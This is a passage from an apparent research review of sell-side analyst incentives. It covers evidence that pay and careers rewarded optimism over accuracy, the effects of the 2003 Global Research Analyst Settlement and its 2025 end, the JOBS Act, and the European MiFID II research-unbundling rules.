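The poll matters to banks because it resembles the votes that investment funds hold to decide how to divide their trading commissions. Once the study allowed for the number of votes an analyst received, the All-Star title made no detectable difference to her pay. Managers told Groysberg and colleagues that they would rather reward analysts for client votes than for trading volume. Good research may persuade a client to keep a share, which produces no trade, and the client then thanks the bank with other business.

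An average share sale by a company the analyst covered was worth about 7.5% in extra pay, or nearly $50,000 at the 2005 median. New and existing banking clients counted about equally, while bond sales and merger advice had no detectable effect. This isn't proof that the bank paid for flattery, because the study didn't test whether optimistic analysts earned more. But an analyst paid this way has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with any company that might sell shares. (American rules later cut the link between pay and banking fees, but the records end too soon to show how much that changed.)

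The bank didn't track forecast accuracy. Its 2005 evaluation booklet listed each analyst's client meetings (140 on average), forecast revisions and returns on buy recommendations, but not forecast errors. "I have never tracked it," the research director said. Good stock-picking earned little unless it brought publicity. Buy recommendations that returned 30% added about 2% to the following year's pay, while a place on the *Journal*'s list added 16% in an estimate that didn't control for other achievements.

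Records from a second large bank, covering 1988 to 1993, and interviews at eleven banks gave similar results. Groysberg and his colleagues doubt that the findings apply to small brokers, which have few All-Stars and little underwriting.

### How accuracy and optimism affect job moves

For a wider range of employers, researchers have had to infer rewards from analysts' job changes. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokers between 1983 and 2000. Each year, they classed the ten or so brokers with the most All-Stars as "high status". These brokers employed about 23% of analysts. Top brokers paid much more, so the study counted a move into this group as a promotion and a move out of it as a demotion.

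They scored each analyst's accuracy on the same scale from 0 to 100 as the studies of lenders' analysts and the walk-down, and averaged her scores over three years. For optimism, they counted how often her forecast was above the average of everyone else's:

optimism score = 100 × (companies on which she was above the others' average) ÷ (companies she covered)

An analyst whose forecasts were above the average for six of her ten companies scored 60. Hong and Kubik also averaged this score over three years, using forecasts made before 1 July of each year.

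The scores for optimism and accuracy are related, because the consensus is usually too high and an analyst who forecasts above it tends to be less accurate. Hong and Kubik therefore compared optimistic analysts with others of similar accuracy, so that the penalty for inaccuracy would not hide part of any reward for optimism. They also adjusted for experience, employer, year, the number of companies an analyst covered and how many other analysts followed those companies.

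In a typical year, 7.8% of experienced analysts at high-status brokers moved to lower-status ones, and 2.7% of those at other brokers moved to high-status ones. The table shows how these rates differed for analysts at the extremes.

| Analyst's record over three years | Chance of moving down | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate 10% | +4.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Most accurate 10% | −2.5 points* | +1.1 points |
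| Most optimistic 10% | −3.2 points | +2.5 points |
| Least optimistic 10% | +0.4 points* | −0.3 points* |

(*Too imprecise to distinguish from zero.)

Being among the most optimistic nearly doubled an analyst's chance of promotion and had a larger effect than being among the most accurate. Pessimists' careers did not clearly suffer. Hong and Kubik suggest that analysts who stand out for their optimism attract new buyers, but that it matters little whether an unenthusiastic analyst is slightly or very negative.

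These moves are rare, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. At the typical rates, the estimates rest on roughly 145 demotions and 170 promotions, and only a small share of those involved the most optimistic tenth of analysts. The study also doesn't prove that brokers rewarded optimism itself. An analyst who writes persuasively about her companies may get noticed for her writing, and persuasive writers may also tend to make high forecasts. Hong and Kubik make a similar point when they ask why more analysts don't just raise their forecasts. They answer that a high forecast needs a convincing report behind it, which takes skill.

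Ke and Yu found that analysts were less likely to lose their jobs if their last forecasts, made just before the results, were low. This also appears to conflict with Hong and Kubik's finding, but Hong and Kubik measured optimism in the first half of the year. An analyst who starts high and ends low could benefit from both tendencies.

### Underwritten shares and the late-1990s boom

If banks want analysts to promote their clients, they should forgive mistakes about those clients more readily. Hong and Kubik tested this by measuring the share of each analyst's companies that her own bank had taken public in the previous year or two. For an analyst with no such companies, being among the least accurate raised the chance of demotion by about six percentage points, while being among the most optimistic lowered it by 1.7 points. If such companies made up a further 5% of her list, the effect of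 inaccuracy shrank by about two points and the effect of optimism grew to almost five.

That is a big change for such a small difference in coverage. Analysts followed about nine companies on average, so 5% is about half a company. Both results are statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual, stricter 5% level. They fit the conflict-of-interest explanation, but they are much weaker than the study's main findings.

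Between 1986 and 1995, being among the least accurate raised an analyst's risk of demotion by 8.1 percentage points, but from 1996 to 2000 it raised the risk by only 4.6. Extreme optimism reduced the risk by about two points in the earlier period and about four in the later one, though this change could more easily be due to chance. Hong and Kubik retell a press story from the time about Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at the broker Merrill Lynch who relied on valuation models and would not go along with technology companies' own projections. He left, and Merrill hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow them. Even after the internet shares that Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill gave him Microsoft to cover, a highly coveted assignment.

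Across the full sample, accuracy still affected who got such assignments. Among analysts who stayed at the same broker, the least accurate were over 20% more likely than others to lose a company that at least 20 analysts followed. Optimism seemed to help analysts keep covering these companies, but the estimates were imprecise.

### Why accuracy matters for jobs but not bonuses

Forecast accuracy seems to affect analysts' job moves but not their pay. Groysberg and his colleagues found that analysts who left their bank for a lower-status one, or disappeared from the forecast database, had made larger errors than their colleagues. They compare this to a contract in which ordinary performance has no effect on pay but a very bad result can lead to dismissal. Such a contract gives an analyst good reason to avoid huge errors but little reason to improve a decent forecast.

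Not every analyst who left had failed. According to the Cato Institute, 24.1% of the star analysts who left investment banks before the reforms of the early 2000s went to hedge funds, private equity or venture capital firms. If good forecasters often leave for such jobs, the link between bad forecasts and dismissal may be stronger than it looks.

Analysts' own accounts agree with the pay records. Brown, Call and colleagues (2015) surveyed 365 analysts and interviewed 18 of them in more depth for *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*. Accurate forecasts and profitable recommendations had relatively little direct effect on their pay, according to Temple University's Fox School of Business. A survey that large must include analysts from well beyond the two banks whose records Groysberg and his colleagues studied.

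But a survey of working analysts leaves out those who lost their jobs because of bad forecasts, so it can't show how much accuracy matters for keeping a job. Analysts may also be reluctant to admit that optimism helps their careers. The evidence that it does comes from job moves, and Hong and Kubik's data end in 2000. The pay records and the survey are more recent, but neither is recent enough to show what banks reward in 2026.

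### Banking fees or trading commissions?

Underwriting can't explain all of the reward for optimism. In Hong and Kubik's study, optimism had its clearest benefit in helping analysts move up from lower-status brokers, few of which did much underwriting. But among analysts at high-status brokers who covered no underwritten companies, the protection optimism gave was too small to distinguish from zero.

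Trading commissions are the most likely alternative, since a favourable forecast can persuade clients to buy. Jackson (2005), in *Trade Generation, Reputation, and Sell-Side Analysts*, found that optimistic analysts and analysts with good reputations both brought their brokers more trades. An analyst may therefore have to choose between a quick gain in commissions and a reputation that would earn more later.

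Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006), in *Which Types of Analyst Firms Are More Optimistic?*, found that analysts at brokers without underwriting could be at least as optimistic as those at investment banks. Malmendier and Shanthikumar counted fewer buy recommendations and more sell recommendations at brokers that did no underwriting, which suggests the opposite. But their count doesn't adjust for which companies each group covers, so it is weak evidence against Cowen and her colleagues.

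The pressure on analysts to generate trades probably depends on who the customers are. Large funds can reward helpful research with votes even when the analyst advises them not to trade. A broker whose private customers don't vote earns commissions only if those customers trade, so its analysts have more reason to favour buy recommendations.

Analysts may also want to please a future employer. *Career concerns of banking analysts* examines analysts who cover banks, some of which might hire them. Their first forecasts of the year were more optimistic, and their last ones more pessimistic, for banks that were potential employers. The same analysts didn't do this for banks unlikely to hire them, so a generally optimistic or cautious temperament probably doesn't explain the pattern. Analysts who showed this bias more strongly were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. The pattern became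 stronger after the Global Settlement, the 2003 agreement between regulators and large banks over conflicts of interest in research.

### What reputation and large investors restrain

Fear for their reputation keeps many analysts close to the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts (ones far from the consensus), even after allowing for accuracy. This discourages young analysts from publishing wildly optimistic forecasts and from being the first to warn of trouble. They can still be slightly optimistic about every company, though. An analyst whose forecasts are always one cent above the others' gets the highest possible optimism score without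 being bold.

An established reputation can reduce the career penalty for inaccurate forecasts. In Hong and Kubik's study, being among the least accurate raised the chance of demotion by 5.2 percentage points for ordinary analysts but only about 1.6 points for All-Stars, evidently because their popularity with investors protected them.

Large investors don't necessarily want unbiased forecasts either. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* reports that analysts who make similar errors each time are less likely to be demoted and more likely to become All-Stars. Suppose one analyst's forecasts are always three cents too low, while another's are two cents too high or too low at random. The second analyst is more accurate, but a client who knows the first analyst's habit can add three cents and get the exact figure. The study finds that analysts deliberately forecast low to become more consistent, and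 that they benefit more from this where institutional investors are more prominent. Small investors who don't know to make the correction get the less accurate number.

Funds do not depend much on analysts' recommendations either. Fewer than 3% of buy-side analysts consider them very useful, according to a survey described in IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014). A fund may therefore vote for an analyst because she knows an industry well or can arrange a meeting with a company's managers, and pay little attention to whether her buy ratings are inflated.

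## Did separating research from investment banking reduce the bias?

Analysts largely stopped favouring their banks' clients at the twelve investment banks that American regulators punished in 2003 and 2004. Analysts at other large banks continued to do so, even though new industry rules covered those banks too. The punished banks had to separate research from banking more strictly than the rest, but they also had more to fear from a second offence, so it is hard to tell which reduced the bias. Evidence from after 2012, when Congress let some analysts back into the IPO process, suggests that analysts' contact with bankers and companies adds to the bias.

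### What investigators found

In April 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, announced a case against Merrill Lynch, based on evidence, some of it from analysts' own e-mails, that the firm had pressed analysts for good ratings to please banking clients. In December 1999 one of the analysts, Henry Blodget, had set a price target of $300 for CMGI, an internet investment company that traded at $120 to $160 and regularly paid banking fees. "This is going all the way to 5," he wrote internally. By June 2002 the shares cost less than a dollar, according to IR Impact's *Behind enemy lines* (2002). Other e-mails called companies with banking ties to Merrill "dogs" or "disasters".

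State and federal regulators then jointly investigated the other big banks. They alleged that bankers evaluated analysts and influenced their pay and which companies they covered, according to *Securities Research* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Bankers also implicitly promised favourable research to potential clients, sometimes with the analyst in the room. *Global Billion Dollar Settlement* adds that several banks made undisclosed payments for research, and that two engaged in "spinning", giving shares in sought-after IPOs to executives who might send the bank business.

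The e-mails are much more direct evidence of deliberate distortion than a mismatch between an analyst's rating and her forecast. But investigators were looking for the worst cases, so the e-mails don't show how common it was.

How much the misleading research cost investors is also disputed. *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) examined 50 cases identified in the settlement, and GAO describes its results as evidence that individual investors lost money to institutions. The economist Erik Sirri argued that the regulators never clearly connected the conflicts of interest to investors' losses.

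### What the banks had to change

Rule 2711 and a nearly identical New York Stock Exchange rule took effect in July 2002 and covered almost every American broker. In April 2003 ten large banks agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement, which cost them more than $1.4 billion in penalties and other payments. Two more banks settled on essentially the same terms in 2004.

| | Industry rules | Extra terms for the settlement banks |
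|---|---|---|
| Pay | No pay based on specific investment-banking deals | No pay based on banking revenue, even indirectly, or on bankers' opinions |
| Supervision | Bankers can't supervise analysts or approve their reports | Bankers have no say in which companies analysts cover |
| Contact | Limits on communication; no analysts at sales pitches (from 2003) or investor road shows (from 2005) | Physically separate departments, and a firewall with a few listed exceptions |
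| Independent research | No requirement | Banks must supply customers with research from outside firms (until July 2009 for most) |

The settlement also made it riskier for the banks to offend again. Madureira (2004) points out in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* that each bank signed a detailed account of its misconduct, which regulators could use in any later case against it.

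### Recommendations before and after

Madureira estimated that, before the rules, an underwriting tie raised the odds of a favourable recommendation by 50%. For example, if an unaffiliated analyst had an even chance of recommending a share, the underwriter's analyst would have had a 60% chance. After the rules, the effect largely disappeared.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations from November 2000 to August 2002 with those from September 2002 to December 2004. In the later period, affiliated analysts, whose bank had the company as a client, were no more likely than others to issue a favourable recommendation. But they were still reluctant to issue an unfavourable one.

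After research was separated from investment banking, favourable recommendations became less common and more informative to investors. Holds and sells became more common but less informative, and recommendations overall became less informative.

Some of the new pessimism was just relabelling. Madureira found that before the rules, the big banks had often given a "hold" rating to shares they expected to do badly. Eight of the first ten settlement banks then introduced new rating scales, and afterwards investors treated these banks' sells as bad news, but not their holds. Other brokers still seemed to disguise sells as holds.

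Chen and Chen (2009) found a smaller improvement than Madureira. They measured conflicts of interest by how much outside money a company raised and how much underwriting the analyst's employer did. According to HKUST (2010), the link between these measures and recommendations weakened by 30% to 45% after Rule 2711.

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because so much else changed at once. Share prices had been falling since 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure had restricted analysts' private access to managers, and brokers had begun publishing the distribution of their ratings. Stock markets had also switched to decimal prices, which altered how shares traded around news. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018) add in *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process* that the industry rules applied to all analysts, so researchers had no natural comparison group.

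### Did earnings forecasts improve too?

In *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010) studied about 1.6 million forecasts of annual earnings at 7,315 companies for the financial years 1996 to 2006. They averaged the forecast errors for each company and month, then used a regression to adjust for economic growth, whether the company made a loss, how far ahead analysts were forecasting and other factors.

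| When analysts made the forecast | Mean error, % of share price | Change from first period after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Before Regulation Fair Disclosure (October 2000) | 1.72 | |
| Between then and the announcement of the settlement (December 2002) | 1.97 | −0.24 points |
| After the announcement | 0.41 | −0.96 points |

The median error fell to about zero for 2004 to 2006, and the walk-down almost disappeared from the median forecasts. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri conclude that the settlement and related rules had neutralised analysts' conflicts of interest.

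Some, but not all, of the raw improvement is explained by the recession of 2001, when profits collapsed after analysts had made their forecasts. Among companies whose financial years ended in December, the mean error was 1.1% to 1.2% of the share price in 1996 and 1997, when the economy was growing quickly, and 0.1% to 0.5% in 2004 to 2006.

The settlement itself is harder to credit, because forecasts improved just as much at banks outside it. Lin and McNichols also found that, before the settlement, underwriters' analysts weren't noticeably more optimistic than other analysts about next year's earnings, so removing the influence of underwriting should have made little difference to these forecasts. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri suggest that other banks feared similar investigations, and that analysts at smaller firms no longer needed optimism to get hired by the big banks. Both explanations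 are plausible, but so is some other change that affected every analyst. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri acknowledge that the settlement's effect can't be separated from that of the related rules.

### Banks inside and outside the settlement

*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) offers the best evidence on what the settlement added. The industry rules covered all banks but the settlement covered only twelve, so the researchers compared how bias changed at those twelve and at other banks between 1998 and 2009. They measured each recommendation against the median for the same company at the time. They counted analysts as affiliated if their bank had sold the company's shares or bonds, or advised it on a merger.

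Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were too favourable at both the twelve sanctioned banks and other banks. Afterwards, the bias fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks but remained strong at the others, according to a summary by Larocque (2017). Analysts at the other banks still gave clients more favourable ratings and fewer unfavourable ones. The switch from five-step to three-step rating scales did not explain the results.

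Kadan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that affiliation no longer made a favourable rating more likely among brokers in general. Their data ended in 2004, five years before Corwin and colleagues' data. Corwin and colleagues also defined affiliation more broadly, which may have captured conflicts that earlier studies missed.

The improvement at the sanctioned banks came partly from new staff. Analysts hired before the settlement remained somewhat biased for a while, but those hired afterwards showed no bias, and by the end of 2009 the bias had disappeared. If the firewall alone had been enough, it should have worked on the earlier hires too. Larocque suggests that the banks changed their culture, hiring or training. Alternatively, the earlier hires may have known some clients for years and sincerely admired them.

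Corwin and colleagues conclude that the settlement made biased research more costly for the sanctioned banks, and that the industry rules were largely ineffective at other large banks. This seems right for the period they studied, but the twelve sanctioned banks were the largest and most closely watched. Madureira quotes a 2004 press report that overworked regulators were spending most of their energy on firms like these, so the same rules might have worked at other banks if regulators had enforced them more strictly.

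GAO reports that regulators found deficiencies in 309 of 791 inspections covering the industry's research rules from 2005 to 2010, but that most were minor, such as incomplete disclosures. Officials took this as a sign that the rules were working, although Corwin and colleagues found clear bias at banks outside the settlement in many of the same years. Analysts can know which companies bring in fees even when their bank keeps its bankers away from their reports.

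Conflicts of interest can also affect labels other than the standard ratings. Since the settlement, many analysts have named a few "top picks" among the shares they rate a buy. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* finds that top picks were more likely to be investment-banking clients. They were also more useful to investors than ordinary buys, so the label isn't merely a favour to those clients. Unlike small investors, institutions could tell good top picks from bad ones.

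### Letting analysts back into the IPO process

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of April 2012 partly reversed the separation for IPOs of companies with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. Underwriters' analysts could again attend pitch meetings, join the bank's investigation of the company, and talk to potential investors before the sale. They still couldn't promise favourable coverage or appear at road shows, and their pay couldn't depend on banking revenue.

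Because the Act left the pay rules alone, it allows a cleaner test of contact than the earlier reforms do. Dambra and colleagues used 506 IPOs from 2004 to mid-2014 that attracted both affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. They looked at each analyst's first quarterly earnings forecast within 180 days of the IPO and calculated:

gap = affiliated analysts' median − unaffiliated analysts' median

effect of the Act = change in gap at smaller companies − change in gap at larger companies

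The comparison with unaffiliated analysts controls for anything unusual about a company, and the comparison with larger companies controls for anything that changed for all underwriters' analysts in 2012. By this measure, the Act made affiliated analysts' forecasts less accurate by 0.42% of the share price, or about 8 cents on a $20 share, which is a lot for one quarter's earnings. Their optimism rose by a similar amount.

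Investors reacted less to these analysts' first reports than they had before the Act, but evidently still trusted them too much, since those who bought after an affiliated analyst began coverage lost 3% to 4% by the company's next earnings announcement. Optimism also became more closely associated with heavy trading and higher IPO prices, both of which earn banks money, though Dambra and colleagues caution that they can't show which caused which.

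The comparison group is small, since only 37 of the larger companies in their wider sample went public after the Act. They also could not observe which meetings analysts attended. According to freewritings.law (2018), a legal blog, it may be hard to tell how much analysts' involvement changed. The settlement banks still had their own restrictions on contact, so their analysts may have gained less freedom than analysts at other banks.

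Access can also make an analyst more cautious. Before Twitter's IPO, the underwriters' analysts, who had met the company's executives, expected its 2015 revenue to be about 28% below the average forecast from four unaffiliated analysts. But the underwriters' analysts shared their forecasts in discussions with the banks' clients and didn't publish them, so a small investor would have seen only the higher numbers.

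### The end of the settlement

Industry-wide rules were expected to replace the settlement eventually. In 2010 a court removed or changed some of its terms, mostly where similar industry rules existed. In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which had taken over from the National Association of Securities Dealers, replaced Rule 2711 with Rule 2241. In June and December 2025 the banks asked the court to end their remaining obligations. The SEC consented on 5 December, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The federal court in Manhattan has since approved the changes, according to *Time to Move On* by Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive.

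Rule 2241 still bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. Analysts can't solicit banking business, and their pay can't depend on what they contribute to it. Brokers must maintain barriers between research and banking and disclose conflicts of interest prominently. Unlike the settlement, the rule also bans giving research to favoured clients first.

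The banks have mainly escaped the near-total ban on direct contact between bankers and analysts. Under the settlement, a lawyer or compliance officer often had to chaperone their conversations. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists some harmless contacts that the banks said the settlement prohibited, such as a banker asking an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call. Under Rule 2241, each firm can decide when a chaperone is necessary.

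Supporters of the change say one set of rules should apply to all firms. The settlement covered only the survivors of the original twelve banks, while Rule 2241 also covers more than 250 other firms. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda, quoted in Lynn's *A Long Time Coming* (2025), also blamed the settlement for a decline in research on small and medium-sized companies. Cook agrees that coverage is shrinking but attributes this to several causes, and the decline alone doesn't show that the settlement was one of them. GAO also worried about unequal rules in 2012, but it recommended that the SEC consider extending the settlement's remaining terms to the whole industry.

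Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025 that ending the settlement could corrupt analysts again. He was especially concerned about the loss of chaperones, and cited an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who had improperly sought business from a company planning an IPO in 2014. Cook replies that FINRA used its own rules to punish that firm and several settlement banks whose analysts had done the same thing. The settlement hadn't prevented those banks' violations, but a few violations don't show that it had no effect, since nobody can count the conversations it deterred.

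The research partly supports Levitt's side. Industry rules alone didn't remove the bias at large banks outside the settlement, at least up to 2009, and Dambra and colleagues found that more contact made analysts more optimistic even with the pay rules in force. But Rule 2241 is stricter than the original 2002 rules, and attending pitch meetings is very different from passing on dial-in details.

It is too early to say whether the bias has returned. SpaceX went public six months after the SEC's consent, and each of its four lead banks had either been part of the settlement or bought a bank that was, as Bank of America did with Merrill Lynch. The lead banks' analysts rated the shares a buy, but so did most other analysts, so those ratings are weak evidence of bias. A better test would be to repeat Corwin and colleagues' comparison with several years of ratings from 2026 onward. If the settlement's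 extra restrictions were still limiting bias, it should now grow faster at the banks released from them than at the others.

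## What happened when investors had to pay for research separately?

When European fund managers had to start paying for research separately in 2018, they became choosier about it, and fewer analysts covered the typical company. The analysts who remained made more accurate earnings forecasts. They had less reason to encourage trading but perhaps more reason to please company managers, so it is less clear whether they became less biased. Britain and the EU have since let fund managers pay for research and trading together again under certain conditions.

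### Who paid before and after

Trading commissions traditionally also paid for research, an arrangement known as bundling. Columbia Business School's *Unbundling of Analyst Research* (2020) points out that bundling let fund managers easily pass the cost of research on to their clients. The commissions came out of the fund, and clients couldn't see how much of each one paid for research.

The EU's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which took effect on 3 January 2018, required brokers to charge separately for research and for carrying out trades. Fund managers could either pay for research themselves or charge their clients for it through a budget agreed in advance.

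Suppose a fund trades €100 million of shares a year and pays a bundled commission of 0.15%. Carrying out the trades alone would cost 0.05%, so the other 0.10% pays for research.

| | Bundled | Separate, manager pays | Separate, clients pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of trading, paid by clients | €50,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Cost of research, paid by clients | €100,000 (hidden in commissions) | €0 | €100,000 (from an agreed budget) |
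| Cost of research, paid by the manager | €0 | €100,000 | €0 |

If the manager pays, the €100,000 comes out of its own profits. Most managers said they would pay for research themselves (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020, *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms*). Managers also had to show that any research they bought helped them invest better. They didn't have to show this for research by their own staff, which gave them another reason to buy less from brokers.

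Supporters of separate payment expected it to reward accuracy, because analysts would have to sell their research on its merits instead of relying on the trades it brought in. Critics expected analysts to drop many companies, especially small ones that few funds own. In one 2017 survey of European investor relations staff, 90% expected fewer analysts to cover their company. But there was also reason to expect the largest companies to lose the most analysts, since a twenty-fifth analyst on a well-known company probably adds very little.

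### Which companies lost analysts?

The main studies compare changes at European companies with changes at American ones, which MiFID II didn't directly cover. Fang and colleagues used data from 2015 to early 2019. The average European company in their sample had 7.19 analysts before the rules and 6.16 afterwards. After allowing for the trend in the United States and Canada and for changes in the companies themselves, they attributed less than half of this drop to MiFID II, a loss of 0.44 analysts per company, or about 6%.

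Guo and Mota (*Should information be sold separately?*, 2021) and Lang, Pinto and Sul (*MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*, 2019) also found that coverage fell, but they disagree with Fang and colleagues about which companies lost the most coverage. Guo and Mota's percentages come from their own summary in IR Impact, *How Mifid II has increased competition and improved research quality*.

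| Study | Average change in coverage | Companies that lost most |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | −6.1% | Small companies, and those with few institutional shareholders |
| Guo and Mota | −7.7% | Large companies (−10.7%), with little change at small and mid-sized ones |
| Lang and colleagues | About −10% | Mid-sized companies (−25%) and large ones (−13%), with no clear change at small ones |

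Some of this disagreement comes from how Fang and colleagues defined a small company, which was one with few assets relative to the number of analysts covering it. Their small group therefore contains many companies with unusually heavy coverage for their size. Lang and colleagues found that, among companies of similar size, those with more analysts lost more analysts, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

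Lang and colleagues also counted only analysts who published quarterly forecasts, and the average European company had fewer than two such analysts before MiFID II. Many small companies may have had none to lose, so the lack of a clear change among them isn't very reassuring.

Small companies were more likely to lose all their analysts. Of the 3,142 European companies in Fang and colleagues' data that had at least one analyst in 2017, 238 had none in 2018. Those 238 typically had assets of around $30 million, compared with nearly $600 million for the rest. This difference would appear even if every analyst were equally likely to leave, because a company with only one analyst loses all its coverage when that analyst leaves. So large companies may still have lost more analysts than small ones.

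It is hard to say how many of the 238 lost their coverage because of MiFID II. Fang and colleagues first estimated that the rules raised the chance of losing all coverage by 6 percentage points. When they compared European companies only with North American ones similar in size, profits and other characteristics, the estimate fell to 1.2 points, which is probably more reliable.

The timing makes it fairly clear that MiFID II caused at least some of the overall decline in coverage. In Lang and colleagues' data, European coverage showed no trend until the last quarter of 2017, when it dropped sharply, and it stayed low throughout 2018. American coverage hardly changed. The European drop began just before the rules took effect, presumably because brokers were preparing for them.

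### Did analysts improve, or did the weak ones leave?

Guo and Mota found that forecast errors for European companies fell by 18% relative to their earlier average. Such an improvement could come entirely from bad forecasters leaving. If three analysts miss a company's earnings by 2, 4 and 9 cents, their average error is 5 cents. If the third stops publishing, the average falls to 3 cents, although neither of the others has improved.

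Fang and colleagues ruled this out by following only analysts who covered the same company before and after the change. They measured:

error = |actual earnings per share − forecast| ÷ |actual earnings per share|

Before MiFID II, earnings forecasts for European companies were off by an average of 24% of actual earnings. Afterwards, the errors of analysts who stayed fell by about 3 percentage points relative to those of analysts covering North American companies, but were still large.

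Studies differ on which analysts left. Guo and Mota found that inaccurate analysts were more likely to drop out. In a 2023 revision of their paper, Lang and colleagues reported that the more accurate, experienced and senior analysts were more likely to leave brokers for fund managers. Both could be true if brokers cut their weakest analysts while funds hired the best. Fang and colleagues found some evidence of hiring by European funds, whose number of in-house analysts rose relative to that of North American funds. These analysts also took part in more conference calls held by European companies and asked more questions. If good analysts moved to funds, their work became private, and small investors could no longer read it.

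The reason the remaining analysts improved is less certain. Guo and Mota attribute the improvement to competition for smaller research budgets. Lang and colleagues found that analysts each covered fewer companies, took longer over their forecasts and predicted more items besides earnings, such as sales. But in Fang and colleagues' data, the average number of companies per analyst rose from 12.7 to 14.0. That figure isn't adjusted for trends elsewhere, so it is weaker evidence, but it casts some doubt on the idea that analysts improved by concentrating on fewer companies.

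MiFID II also made individual analysts harder to follow in the data. In September 2018 the owner of the I/B/E/S database announced that it would hide the names of analysts at 88 brokers because of the rules. It also said it would remove the bank UBS's forecasts from the detailed records. An analyst whose name is hidden can look like one who has left. This shouldn't affect Fang and colleagues' counts of analysts per company, which come from a separate summary file.

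The evidence that recommendations improved is weaker. Fang and colleagues found that European share prices moved about 3.1% over the two days after a recommendation, up from 2.8% before MiFID II. But the improvement relative to North America was no longer statistically significant when they compared similar companies and analysts. Liu and Yezegel (2020), in *Was MiFID II effective in unbundling execution and research services?*, found no change in the value of revised recommendations.

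### Less pressure to sell trades, more to please managers?

MiFID II seems to have weakened analysts' incentive to bring in trades with optimistic reports. Liu and Yezegel found that investors traded as much in response to recommendation changes as they had before the rules, but much less of that trading went through the analyst's own broker.

*MiFID II and the unbundling of analyst research from trading execution* also reports a change in analysts' behaviour. After MiFID II, analysts' optimism about a share became less closely linked in Europe to how much of the trading in that share their broker handled, as one would expect if optimism had become less useful for winning orders.

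But separate payment may have strengthened analysts' incentive to please the managers of the companies they cover. Analysts who have to sell their research need information that clients can't get elsewhere, and managers are one of the best sources. Lang and colleagues (2019) found that after MiFID II, European analysts issued more buy and strong buy ratings and made earnings forecasts that were easier for companies to beat. Earlier researchers had linked this combination to analysts who want to please managers.

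The extra buy ratings may have an innocent explanation. The same study found that analysts were issuing fewer holds, perhaps because clients are unlikely to pay for advice to do nothing. Moving away from holds produces more buys even if analysts are no keener to please anyone, but it doesn't explain the beatable forecasts. The abstract of the 2023 revision mentions neither the buy ratings nor the beatable forecasts, so the two results deserve less weight than the findings on coverage and accuracy.

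Liu and Yezegel, by contrast, found that forecasts became less biased. This may not contradict Lang and colleagues. If forecasts are usually too high, analysts who lower theirs to please managers will make the average forecast look less biased, at least until it falls below what companies earn.

### Did investors end up knowing less?

More accurate forecasts from fewer analysts could leave investors better or worse informed overall. Researchers often judge this by a share's bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell it. Traders usually demand a wider gap when they fear that others know more.

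Two studies, one by Fang and colleagues and one by Lang and colleagues, found that spreads widened in Europe relative to North America. Lang and colleagues also found that share prices moved more when companies announced earnings, which suggests that analysts had told investors less beforehand. But MiFID II also changed the rules on high-frequency trading and trade reporting, and Fang and colleagues do not attribute the wider spreads to research payments alone.

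European regulators were less worried. *MiFID II research unbundling* (2020), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, examined 8,000 listed companies between 2006 and 2019 and found no material evidence of harm. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), called the evidence on smaller companies inconclusive, according to Markets Media's *MiFID II Increases Research Unbundling in US*. He was more concerned that brokers were selling "all you can eat" research packages very cheaply. A broker that sells research below cost may still be using it to attract trades, which the rules were meant to stop.

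Companies made up for some of the lost research. *The Effects of MiFID II on Voluntary Disclosure* finds that EU companies gave more thorough earnings guidance, especially where analysts had cut back, and that this offset the harm to trading conditions. Investors may have ended up with a similar amount of information, but more of it came from the companies, which have an interest in how it sounds.

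### When the company pays for the research

A company that has lost its analyst coverage can also pay a research firm to cover it. The reports are usually free to investors, which helps small companies that no broker finds worth covering. This sponsored research has spread in Europe since MiFID II.

Sponsored research has much the same conflict of interest as an issuer-pays credit rating. A sponsor has little reason to renew a contract with a research firm that tells investors to sell the sponsor's shares. A fixed fee paid in advance reduces this pressure, but only until the contract runs out. Some providers publish no buy or sell ratings, which are the easiest thing to inflate, but they can still be generous in their earnings forecasts. The size of the resulting bias is unclear.

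The EU now lets providers label sponsored reports "issuer-sponsored research" only if the reports follow a code of conduct. Otherwise, providers must call them marketing communications. This should help readers recognise sponsored reports, but it won't help them judge how far to discount the forecasts.

### The partial return to bundling

Governments began to relax the rules within a few years. In early 2022 the EU let managers pay jointly for trading and for research on companies worth less than €1 billion, and Britain allowed the same for companies worth less than £200 million.

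Britain's Investment Research Review, which the government had commissioned from the lawyer Rachel Kent, went further in July 2023 and recommended that managers be free to choose how they pay for research. One reason was access to American research. Under American rules, brokers that accept separate payment for research must register as investment advisers, which brings extra regulation. The SEC had temporarily waived this requirement for brokers paid by clients subject to MiFID II, but the waiver ended that month.

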